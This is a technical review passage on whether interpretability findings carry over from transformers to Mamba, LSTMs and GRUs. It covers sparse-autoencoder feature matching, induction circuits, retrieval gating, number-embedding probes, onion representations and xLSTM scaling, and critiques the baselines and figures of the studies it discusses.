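Simpler features tended to match better. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity based on the passages that activated it most. Features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Matches for more complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. The team suggests that two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a middling score doesn't mean that one model lacks the concept.

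The high scores come largely from features that register which token is present. Both architectures make that information easy to find because the residual stream starts out as the vector for the current token. SAEs would probably find many matching single-token features even in an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba. Wang and colleagues used the models' neurons as their low baseline and found almost no similarity, but this doesn't measure how well SAE features would match if the models had learned nothing. Training SAEs on networks with random weights would have provided that baseline.

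### Induction, one token later

A circuit is a stricter test of universality than a feature, because it involves how a model's parts work together. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if a text contains "Mary Jones" and later "Mary", the model predicts "Jones".

In transformers, two attention heads in different layers work together to predict that B will follow A when the pair has appeared earlier in the text. The first, a previous-token head, writes information about A into the vector at B's position. When A appears again, the second, an induction head, uses that information to find B and copy it.

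Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how Mamba predicts B after a second A when B followed the first. They ran the model on a text with this pattern and on a copy in which another token replaced B, then moved selected internal activations from the second run into the first. If this weakened the prediction of B, the replaced activations carried information about B. Replacing layer 17's recurrent state just before the second A lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 units, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing layer 20's state lowered it by at most 2 units, and most other layers had little effect.

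They then traced how B gets into that state. Mamba's short convolution combines the current token with the three before it, and in layer 17 it combines A and B at the position after B. Replacing the input to the state at that position lowered the score by at least 9 units, while replacing it at B's position changed the score by at most 0.01. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif, because Mamba writes a token into its state one step late. They saw it again in a second task, in which the model has to work out who received something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle to". Nothing in Mamba's design prevents it from writing the token immediately, and they don't know why it writes it late.

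Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and the transformer implement the same induction algorithm, though they acknowledge that their comparison of circuits is qualitative. Their conclusion is fair at a coarse level, since both models join a token to the one before it, store the pair, and look it up when the first token appears again. But Mamba uses a convolution and a state where the transformer uses two attention heads, and it stores the pair at a different position. Whether induction counts as a universal circuit therefore depends on the level of detail the claim is about.

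### Why one study reports 99.98% and another 5%

*Towards Universality* includes two easier comparisons that help readers interpret its average score of 0.74. Without such comparisons, readers could draw almost any conclusion from a score, and two papers from 2026 show how widely results can differ.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M at the middle layer of each, over ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active on a token whenever its value was above zero. For a pair of features they computed the Jaccard similarity,

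$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}},$$

and for each of Mamba's 12,288 features they kept the Pythia feature with the highest $J$. They classed a Mamba feature as aligned if that best score was above 0.35, and 12,285 of them, or 99.98%, passed. From this they argue that the statistics of language largely determine which concepts a model learns, whatever its architecture.

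The cut-off of 0.35 comes from the scores themselves, which ran from 0.234 to 0.411. With a cut-off of 0.42, no feature at all would have been aligned. It helps to translate the scores into overlaps. If two features are active equally often and share a fraction $s$ of their tokens, then

$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

A score of 0.35 corresponds to $s \approx 0.52$, so an "aligned" pair may agree on only about half of its tokens. On the same assumption, the best-matched pair in the study, which scored 0.411, would agree on 58%.

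It's also unclear what score chance would produce. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction $p$ of all tokens, their expected overlap is $s = p$, and the same formula applies. Features active on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005 by chance, so 0.35 would be impressive even as the best of many candidates. Features active on 52% of tokens would score 0.35 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features are active. SAE features are meant to be active rarely, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches and a long tail of poor ones. But nearly all of Nagaraj and colleagues' features scored between 0.35 and 0.41, which is an oddly narrow range for rare features. Counting even the faintest activity as "active" may partly explain it.

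Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline distribution, and describe their thresholds as a way of dividing up the observed data. They suggest that future work compare random pairs of features. Another option would be to adapt the correction that Gröger and colleagues applied to vision and language models. One could shift Mamba's activity record by several thousand tokens, so that the two models' activity no longer corresponds to the same words, and repeat the search for best matches. Each feature would keep its rate of activity, and the new scores would measure how well features match by chance when there are many candidates.

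Of the three features that failed the cut-off, one responded to the "External links" heading at the end of Wikipedia articles, another to separators in web addresses, and the third to an unrelated mixture of web addresses, hyphens and foreign names. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesise that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to pack unrelated bits of formatting together. But, as they acknowledge, a smaller dictionary can also force unrelated things into one feature, and their Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features while their Pythia dictionary had 32,768.

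*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result, that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. The figure appears in an appendix, next to three scores between 0 and 1: 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.23 for functional similarity and 0.57 for "architectural equivalence". The passage doesn't explain how they tested whether a feature transfers, so it's hard to say what the other 95% failed to do.

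Mohan and colleagues' set-up also differs from that of Wang and colleagues in ways that would lower agreement. They describe their transformer, GPT-2 Small, as trained on WikiText-2, a small Wikipedia collection, whereas Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile, so differences between the two models may come from the data. Their autoencoders also compressed a layer of 768 numbers into 230 units instead of spreading the activity over a large dictionary. Each "feature" is therefore one dimension of a compact summary, which is unlikely to match the single-meaning features that Wang and colleagues looked for.

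Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In comparing how strongly each model can amplify a small disturbance, Mohan and colleagues give averages of 3,522.67 for Mamba and 251.46 for GPT-2. They say that the first is 25.71 times the second, but the ratio of the two averages is about 14.

In another experiment, they disturbed parts of Mamba and of a transformer, then measured how well each model could still complete factual statements, such as one naming a country's capital, in nine categories. They used perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Mamba's perplexity rose in all nine categories, by between 46% and 475%, while the transformer's rose in two and fell in seven. They conclude that Mamba keeps its factual knowledge in relatively few, overlapping parts. However, they chose the parts of Mamba to disturb through its step size, which controls how the recurrent state updates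 and which a transformer doesn't have. These parts made up 668 of the 768 dimensions they examined, so the two disturbances may not have been equally severe.

The figures of 99.98% and 5% don't contradict each other, because they come from different transformers and different definitions of a feature. Neither is a good estimate of how much the two architectures share. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more useful because it uses a fixed pair of models trained on the same text and includes a reference score from a second transformer.

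### Global shape and local neighbourhoods

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared whole representations instead of single features. They used two pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. They also examined Jamba2, a hybrid that alternates Mamba and transformer layers and has about three billion weights. They took all their measurements from the residual stream.

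They first asked how evenly each model uses the dimensions available to it. Collect the vectors for many tokens in a matrix and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be its singular values, which describe how far the cloud of vectors extends in each direction. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr).$$

This measure equals $d$ if the cloud extends equally in all $d$ directions and 1 if the cloud is a line. They also calculated the share of the variance along the cloud's longest direction, and IsoScore, which is 1 when the vectors are spread equally in all directions.

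On about 500,000 tokens of educational web text, the state-space models had a higher effective dimensionality than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers, and spread their variance more evenly. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variance. Other transformers from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same pattern.

The hybrid gives better evidence about the cause than the pairs do, because it contains both kinds of layer in one network with the same training history. After each attention layer in Jamba2, the number of effective dimensions fell and the share of the longest direction rose. Both measures then gradually returned towards their earlier values over the following Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write that IsoScore also rose after attention, which would mean a more even spread and contradicts their argument, but the other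 two measures agree with each other. They conclude that attention is the main reason transformer representations concentrate along a few directions.

The Jamba2 experiment is useful but limited. The model's developers chose the number and positions of the attention layers, and nobody retrained it with a layer of one kind replaced by the other. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe a transformer layer as also containing a feed-forward part, so a clean test would separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward part. Even so, the change repeatedly follows attention within one network, which makes it hard to attribute to data, tokenizer or seed.

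The difference in overall architecture seems to matter little for what the models store. The researchers trained small autoencoders to compress a single token's vector through a bottleneck, put the reconstructed vector back into the model, and measured how much its predictions changed. Pythia and Mamba lost accuracy at similar rates as the bottleneck narrowed, except at Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. The two models' layer-by-layer error curves had correlations between 0.85 and 0.91.

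They also trained probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation or a work's genre, off the vectors, using Wikipedia sentences that state those facts. They limited how many dimensions each probe could use and found that both architectures needed about the same number. Removing the directions with the most variance reduced probe accuracy by similar amounts in both. The transformer's probes should have lost more accuracy if its long direction carried most of the facts.

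The final comparison was of which inputs lie close together in each model. It used CKA, the measure that compares tables of similarities, after rescaling each model's vectors so that the long direction no longer dominated. Alignment between Pythia and Mamba was much higher for sentences that all expressed the same relation than for general text. The gap remained without the rescaling, with average scores of 0.78 within relations and 0.52 on general text. The comparison also used the neighbour measure from the work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, with 10 neighbours among 10,000 tokens. Overlap was high between layers at similar relative depth, and the Falcon pair showed the same pattern.

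Unrelated representations would score about 0.001 on the neighbour measure with these numbers, by the formula of Gröger and colleagues. The CKA result needs more caution, because they also showed that CKA rises when there are few inputs relative to the width of the network. A single relation probably supplies fewer examples than the 10,000 tokens of general text, which could explain part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.52.

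Some of the local agreement may also reflect repeated words rather than meaning. In the sentences about relations, the researchers took each vector at the last token of the answer, and many answers repeat. Many sentences about continents, for example, have the answer "Europe". Both models would place the copies of "Europe" near each other, and this alone would raise the alignment. The same may happen in general text, where many of a token's nearest neighbours could be the same token in other sentences. Comparing only neighbours that are different words would show how much of the agreement concerns meaning.

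Pythia's developers released intermediate versions of the model, and local agreement with the finished Mamba was already high after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total. The overall shape of Pythia's representations did not settle until about 25% of training. Local agreement thus appears early in training, while the difference between the architectures takes shape later. Mamba's developers released no intermediate versions, so nobody could check whether it follows the same course.

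Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also cite Fu and others (2026), who found that Mamba and transformers develop matching geometries for numbers. The pattern of local agreement without global agreement resembles the one Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models.

### Copying and retrieval

Two models can have similar features and still behave differently. The clearest known difference between Mamba and transformers is how well they retrieve information from earlier in the text. Jelassi and others argued in 2024 that transformers are better than state-space models at copying, and introduced a test in which the model reads a phonebook and then must return one person's number.

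The usual explanation is the size of the recurrent state. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, so the numbers in a phonebook with 200 entries carry about 6,600 bits, and the names add more. If the name to look up appears only at the end of the input, the model has to keep all of this in a state of fixed size. A transformer can store the keys and values of every earlier token and attend to them when the name appears.

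If this explanation is right, the problem should disappear when the question comes first, because the model then needs to keep only one number. But Waleffe and others found in 2024 that Mamba still did much worse than transformers even then. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz looked for the reason in *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), using two models with 7.3 and 8 billion weights built on Mamba-2, the second version of the design.

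Each layer of Mamba updates its state by

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t .$$

The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token's vector $x_t$, and $\Delta_t$ works as a gate. Because the entries of $A$ are negative, a large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the old state and writes the new token, while a small one keeps most of the old state and adds little of the new token. To return the right number, the layer needs a large $\Delta_t$ at the digits of the wanted entry and a $\Delta_t$ near zero at every later token. Suppose the state is a single number and $A = -1$. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.01 at each of the next 500 tokens, a fraction $e^{-5}$ of the stored value survives, which is less than 1%. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.001, 61% survives.

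Yarden and colleagues compared two versions of the task, one in which the wanted entry looked like all the others and one in which the word "target" came directly before it. On long phonebooks, adding this word more than doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight model. The state had the same capacity in both versions, so capacity can't explain the difference. When the word was present, the gates also distinguished the wanted digits from other digits more sharply and in earlier layers.

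One experiment tested whether the gates cause the difference in accuracy by copying the gate values at the ten digits of the wanted number from the flagged run into the unflagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse exchange lowered it to the unflagged level. Enlarging the gates at those ten tokens by a constant factor made accuracy nearly perfect, while shrinking them severely reduced it. The state can evidently hold the number if the gates let it in.

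The gates fail because the information they depend on arrives late. Probes on the token vectors showed that a clear signal that an entry was the wanted one took nearly ten layers to develop in the unflagged version, compared with one or two when the entry was flagged. The gates responded several layers after that. But changing the gates improved accuracy only in the early and middle layers, so many of the important updates to the state had happened before the gates could respond to the wanted entry.

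Because of this difference, a universality claim about features could hold for Mamba and transformers even though the models perform differently. Mamba's later layers represent whether an entry matches the question, and a study of features there could find a counterpart in a transformer. But Mamba needs this information at an earlier layer to act on it. Its poor retrieval may also help explain why developers of hybrid models keep some attention layers, although cost and other aspects of quality also affect that choice.

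### Whether the tools carry over

The studies above provide some evidence that methods developed on transformers work on other architectures. SAEs, probes and path patching all gave usable results on Mamba, because they need only recorded activity and a way to change it. Mohan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Paulo and others that applied two more methods to Mamba, the tuned lens and contrastive activation addition. The tuned lens translates the activity of a middle layer into the model's provisional prediction of the next token. Contrastive activation addition steers a model by adding the difference between its activity on two contrasting sets of examples.

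Methods built around attention take more work to apply to state-space models. Mamba has no attention heads, but unrolling its state update shows how much each earlier token contributes to the current output. Ali and others showed how to arrange these contributions in a table like a transformer's attention map. Mohan and colleagues used such tables to choose which parts of Mamba's activity to multiply by a constant as the model ran. They report that this improved performance by 8.27% on average over seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In one of their checks, however, the chosen intervention left accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark at the unsteered level of 72.5%, while interventions in other places lowered it. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of 17.5% on the same benchmark. The evidence that this steering method works is therefore mixed.

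A tool can also work correctly and still mislead a researcher who tests the wrong position. Someone who knew the induction circuit from transformers might look for information about B in Mamba's state at B's own position. They would find almost no effect there and could conclude that Mamba has no such circuit, although Mamba writes the information one token later. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing several positions.

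If a researcher can train separate probes for the same property on Pythia and Mamba, the probing method carries over. A safety team that wants to reuse its existing probe on a new model also needs corresponding directions in the two models, or a translation between their vector spaces. Nagaraj and colleagues infer from their 99.98% result that transformer methods are likely to transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity", but they didn't test any transfer, and the baseline problem weakens the inference.

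Missing tools also affect what researchers compare. Nagaraj and colleagues could download a ready-made SAE for Pythia-70M, but they found no robust public one for the middle layers of Mamba-130M and had to train their own, so the two dictionaries differ in size. Differences in tooling can therefore look like differences between architectures.

### What the pairs have in common

Pythia and Mamba differ in how they move information between tokens, but both have a residual stream and both learned to predict the next token of the same text. Agreement between them is good evidence that a trait doesn't require attention. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the trait requires a residual stream, because every network in them has one.

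Even the way the tokens exchange information may differ less than it seems. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, put three designs into one form, in which the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over earlier positions, $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\,x_j$. For Mamba-2 the weights are

$$M_{ij} = (A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,(C_i \cdot B_j).$$

The first factor makes the contribution of older tokens fade, and the second has the same form as linear attention, which omits the softmax step and needs less computation than ordinary attention. Yang and colleagues argue from the rank of blocks of this matrix (roughly, the number of independent patterns a block can hold) that Mamba can express more than linear attention and less than ordinary attention. Their bound for Mamba exceeds the one for linear attention only if the fading factor adds to the rank. In their formula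 each $A_t$ is a single number, so for a block of later positions $i$ and earlier positions $j$, the product of these numbers splits into one part that depends on $i$ and another that depends on $j$. The fading factor therefore has rank one on that block and doesn't raise the rank, so the two bounds are equal with their typical settings.

Experiments with image models tested how well each model's activity separates the main object in a picture from its background. Ordinary attention did best, Mamba came second with noisier backgrounds, and linear attention came last. The designs therefore behave differently in practice, but all three compute a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so a universality claim that covers them still covers only a small part of the possible designs.

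The studies also reuse the same few models. Wang and colleagues, Nagaraj and colleagues, and Mohan and colleagues all examined Mamba-130M, and most of the transformers in the paired comparisons belong to the Pythia family. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than the number of papers. The Falcon pair and RWKV add some variety, but all these networks passed the selection filter.

The feature and geometry comparisons leave out Mamba's recurrent state, the part that differs most from a transformer. SAEs, CKA and neighbour measures were all applied to the residual stream, which both designs have in the same form. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz state that they didn't investigate the recurrent state because the residual stream gave them a common framework. A transformer has no direct counterpart to this state, and its nearest equivalent is the growing store of keys and values. If the two designs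 represent the past differently, much of the difference could be in the recurrent state and the key-value store, and these comparisons could have missed it.

Wang and colleagues examined the state in their work on induction, and Yarden and colleagues trained probes on it. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and tried to read the wanted person's profession off the state at positions after the entry. When the entry had a flag, the probes succeeded more often and in earlier layers. But they compared two versions of the task, both in Mamba. Researchers could run the same test on a transformer by training a probe on its stored keys and values. The two stores have different shapes, so comparing their geometry directly would be difficult, but researchers could still compare which facts about the earlier text each one preserves and at which layer.

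## Recurrent networks, and what happens when they are given transformer parts

The classic LSTM has no residual stream or normalisation, so it can be used to test traits that Mamba and the transformer share. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a transformer and two linear recurrent networks (Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet) on the same text and compared how they represent the numbers from 0 to 999.

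### Two tests for one trait

The Llama-3 tokenizer, which these models used, gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. Each number $n$ therefore has one embedding $e(n)$, the vector that the network looks up when the token occurs. Fu and colleagues put the $N = 1000$ embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly they oscillate at each frequency $\nu$. The strength, or power, is

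$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Bigl\|\sum_{n} e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n)\Bigr\|^2 + \Bigl\|\sum_{n} e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n)\Bigr\|^2\right).$$

The power at frequency $\nu = 1/10$ is large if some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. A spike is a peak that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies. Earlier work found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, and several studies took them as a sign that the models had learned the corresponding arithmetic.

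The second test is a linear probe that predicts the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, written $n \bmod T$. For $T = 10$ the remainder is the last digit, and for $T = 2$ it tells odd numbers from even ones. The researchers fitted the probe on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest. They scored it by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the accuracy $a$ for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

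A score of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. At $T = 10$, a score of 85% means the probe gets the last digit right about 87% of the time.

Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba, Kimi-Linear, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The spikes also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because writers favour round numbers. Fu and colleagues call this agreement spectral convergence. This universality claim has held in every test so far, but a network could have the spikes by recording only how common each token is.

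The probe separated the systems. The new models had about 300 million weights, and each trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their scores at $T = 10$ depended on both the architecture and the optimiser:

| Architecture | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | near 0 |

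The transformer ranks first with Muon and Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW, so their order depends on the optimiser. Someone who had trained with only one optimiser could have mistaken its effect for a difference between architectures. The LSTM, which the team trained only with AdamW, scored far below the other three, whichever optimiser those were trained with. It was near chance for every remainder the team tried, although its spikes were more prominent than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues use "geometric convergence" for the stricter trait, in which a linear probe can separate the remainders.

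Model size also affects the result. In eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, the probe was nearly perfect at $T = 2$, 5 and 10. At $T = 3$, GPT-2 scored below chance, Llama-3.2-3B reached 74, and Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B were above 99. At $T = 7$, only DeepSeek-V3, the largest, did well, with 84. A researcher who sampled only small models would have concluded that language models don't encode these remainders.

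### Why a spike doesn't guarantee separable remainders

Sort the numbers into $T$ classes by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in class $r$ and $\mu$ the average over all numbers. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

So the power at period $T$ measures exactly how far apart the class averages are, not how widely the members of each class scatter around their average.

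Fu and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. The first is that if $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can beat chance. Read literally, this is slightly too strong, because a cut-off can partly separate the values −1, −1, 2 from 0, 0, 0 although both groups average zero. It does hold for logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, when it is fitted to all the numbers. The second part is that $\Phi_T$ can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

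The proof of the second half uses embeddings with a single dimension:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor .$$

With $T = 10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits, so 37 becomes $7A + 3B$. If $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, numbers ending in 7 map to values between 35 and 38, and numbers ending in 8 map to values of 40 or more, so a linear probe can tell them apart perfectly.

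When $B$ is raised to 5, the numbers 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82, 91 and 100 all land on the value 50, and each has a different last digit. Numbers with different last digits share a position along most of the line. The 1,000 numbers occupy only 109 positions, and a classifier can be right about at most one number at each, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%. But $\Phi_{10}$ hasn't changed, because it depends only on $A$, and the power at period 10 is still 100 times the power at the neighbouring frequencies. The published proof sets $B$ above 45, where the peak is at most about 1.2 times as high as its surroundings, so $B = 5$ better illustrates a visible spike that barely helps a probe.

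Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can choose the direction in which the classes separate best. The relevant quantity is the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them,

$$J = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v},$$

where the matrix $S_B$ describes the spread of the class averages and $S_W$ the spread inside the classes. Fu and colleagues show that for a given spike, $J$ can vary by a factor of up to $(T-1)\,\mathrm{cond}(S_W)$. The condition number $\mathrm{cond}(S_W)$ is the within-class variance in the widest direction divided by the variance in the narrowest. For the LSTM it was 8,569, so at $T = 10$ the same spike is compatible with values of $J$ that differ by a factor of about 77,000. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its $J$ was about a hundredth as large. Its periodic signal lay mostly along directions in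 which numbers with the same last digit already differed a lot.

### What the text and the tokenizer contribute

To find what the trait depends on in the data, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text. In one version, they replaced each number with a random draw from the overall frequency distribution. The spikes remained, but the probe's score fell to chance. In another, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, so the sequences were still realistic but no longer related to the surrounding words. The score at $T = 10$ fell from 85.4 to 28.8.

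The network also learns about numbers from their interactions with each other. The score was 45.0 when a mask prevented any number from interacting with another, and 77.2 with up to eight numbers in each block. Longer context also helped, raising the score from 40.6 for a model that saw text in windows of two tokens to 72.0 for one with windows of 64. Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached 29.3, and PPMI, a table of word associations computed directly from counts, reached 27.1, so even methods without layers get part of the trait from the text. Karkada and colleagues found something similar for the circle of months, but for numbers the simple methods recover much less than a transformer does.

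The tokenizer turned out to matter when the team trained transformers from scratch on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits. Each group of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000,

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000,$$

and the models learned nearly perfect remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with either optimiser. When every operand and answer fitted in a single token, the probe stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random seed. In a further test on six-digit sums, a tokenizer that gave most numbers one token removed both the spikes and the separable remainders.

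A tokenizer is therefore another part that networks can share. All the models in the comparison of architectures used Llama-3's tokenizer, so their agreement partly reflects how it splits numbers.

### An LSTM with residual connections

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 didn't help, so excessive depth doesn't explain the failure. Fu and colleagues then added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM without changing its recurrent cells. The probe's score rose from chance to 85 at $T = 2$ and to 39 at $T = 10$, where a score of 39 corresponds to getting the last digit right about 45% of the time. The condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

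Adding a residual connection was the only change in this experiment, and it made remainders at least partly separable. Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of one part in this way. If the result holds more generally, separable remainders are an example of a trait that spreads because selection favours the part that produces it, since nobody adopted residual connections for their effect on number embeddings.

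It also complicates the title *Convergent Evolution*. Biologists call similar traits convergent if they arose independently, like the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, and homologous if they were inherited from a common ancestor. The spikes are a good candidate for convergence, since even word counts have them. But the transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet all have a residual stream and the same kind of normalisation, which later designs adopted from earlier ones. Part of their similarity in separable remainders may therefore be closer to homology.

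The experiment doesn't establish how much of the agreement the residual connection explains. The recovery was partial, with the modified LSTM still below the transformer at $T = 5$ and $T = 10$. The LSTM also differed from the other networks in several other ways. It had 232 million weights against about 320 million, or 101 million against 185 to 189 million without the embedding table. It had no normalisation, and it trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Any of these could account for the remaining difference. The result also covers only one trait in one study.

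Residual connections may shape the embeddings directly, perhaps because they pass the current token's vector unchanged to later layers. They may also act indirectly, by letting the LSTM learn more from the same text, in which case any change that lowered its loss would have produced the trait. Comparing the two LSTMs at equal loss would help distinguish these explanations. If the indirect explanation is right, the claim "all networks that predict text well enough encode the last digit" could still be true, because the plain LSTM would not predict text well enough for the claim to apply.

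Residual connections aren't strictly necessary, since word2vec and PPMI lack them and still scored much higher than the plain LSTM. These scores suggest that a deep stack of LSTM layers may keep the embedding table from learning what the text would otherwise teach it, and that residual connections may reduce this effect. The probe also read only the embedding table, so it would miss the last digit if an LSTM worked it out in later layers.

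### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Fu and colleagues, like most interpretability researchers, asked whether a trait is linear, meaning it corresponds to directions in the space of activity. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks generally encode concepts this way, and its strong form holds that they always do. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to the strong form in a gated recurrent network, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*.

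They trained GRUs of different sizes to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks got at least 95% of the sequences exactly right. A GRU has to hold the whole sequence in one state vector, and the team proposed three ways it might do so. It could give each position its own subspace, a separate set of directions. It could give a subspace to each pair of neighbouring symbols. Or it could use the same directions for every position and mark the order by size:

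$$h \approx \sum_{j} s_j \odot E[i_j],$$

where $E[i_j]$ is a vector for the symbol at position $j$ and the scale $s_j$ shrinks roughly exponentially as $j$ grows.

Suppose the sequence is C, A, T and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state is then the vector for C plus a tenth of the vector for A plus a hundredth of the vector for T. The vector for C is the largest part, so the output layer produces C. The network receives C as its next input and subtracts the vector for C from the state, which leaves A as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

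They tested each proposal by intervention. If it described the state correctly, editing the state accordingly should make the network repeat a sequence with the intended symbols changed. The share of successful edits depended on the size of the state:

| Size of the state | A subspace per position | A subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
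| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks stored the sequence only by magnitude, while the largest used a separate direction for each symbol in each position. The magnitude edit probably works on the largest networks too because their gates also close in order, which a set of shrinking scales can imitate. The smallest networks probably lacked room for separate directions, since thirty symbols in nine positions need 270 distinguishable directions and the onion needs 30. In the 64-unit network, linear and small nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, and only probes that removed the symbols one after another succeeded.

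Here the architecture, task and training recipe were the same, and the form of the representation changed with network size alone. It would therefore be false to claim that recurrent networks in general store sequences by magnitude, or that they in general store them linearly. An accurate claim would have to specify how large the network is relative to its task. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream, so similar pressure could exist there. They suspect that LSTMs, transformers and state-space models can form onions too, but they didn't test this. Onions also suit only tasks that recall items in order or in reverse, and their capacity depends on numerical precision.

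A later paper, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), supports half of the idea. It examined how neural models encode the order of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. The vector for a phoneme was longest at the first position in a word and shorter at later ones, as the onion account predicts. But its direction also changed with position, whereas in the onion account each symbol keeps one direction. A "spiral" account, in which the vector both shrinks and rotates, fitted better. The two accounts did about equally well over the first few positions, but the onion account became much worse from the fourth onwards.

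*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the GRU result among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, along with the circles on which transformers place the days of the week. It also warns that evidence of linear encoding for one feature doesn't justify assuming it for another. The same caution applies to Fu and colleagues' probe, which could miss a remainder that a network stores nonlinearly.

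### Rebuilding the LSTM

The best-known recurrent network with a transformer's layout is xLSTM, which LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues introduced in 2024. It places modified LSTM cells inside residual blocks. The version with seven billion weights uses only mLSTM cells, which allow parallel training, and alternates them with feed-forward layers, just as a transformer alternates attention layers with them. This version therefore differs from a transformer mainly in how information moves between tokens.

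Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared this design with a transformer of the Llama-2 type in 672 training runs, on models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For any given amount of computation, xLSTM reached a lower loss. The best xLSTM for each amount of computation was also larger than the best transformer, because its recurrence takes less computation than attention and leaves more for the other layers.

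Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for these best models and found that both architectures fell close to a single line, which they suggest reflects a universal relationship between performance and size. This resembles universality in the physicists' sense, in that the curve doesn't depend on how tokens exchange information. But the two architectures also share feed-forward layers, an optimiser, a training recipe and a dataset, so the curve may depend on any of those. A plain LSTM stack would also have to fall on this line for the relationship to hold for recurrent networks in general.

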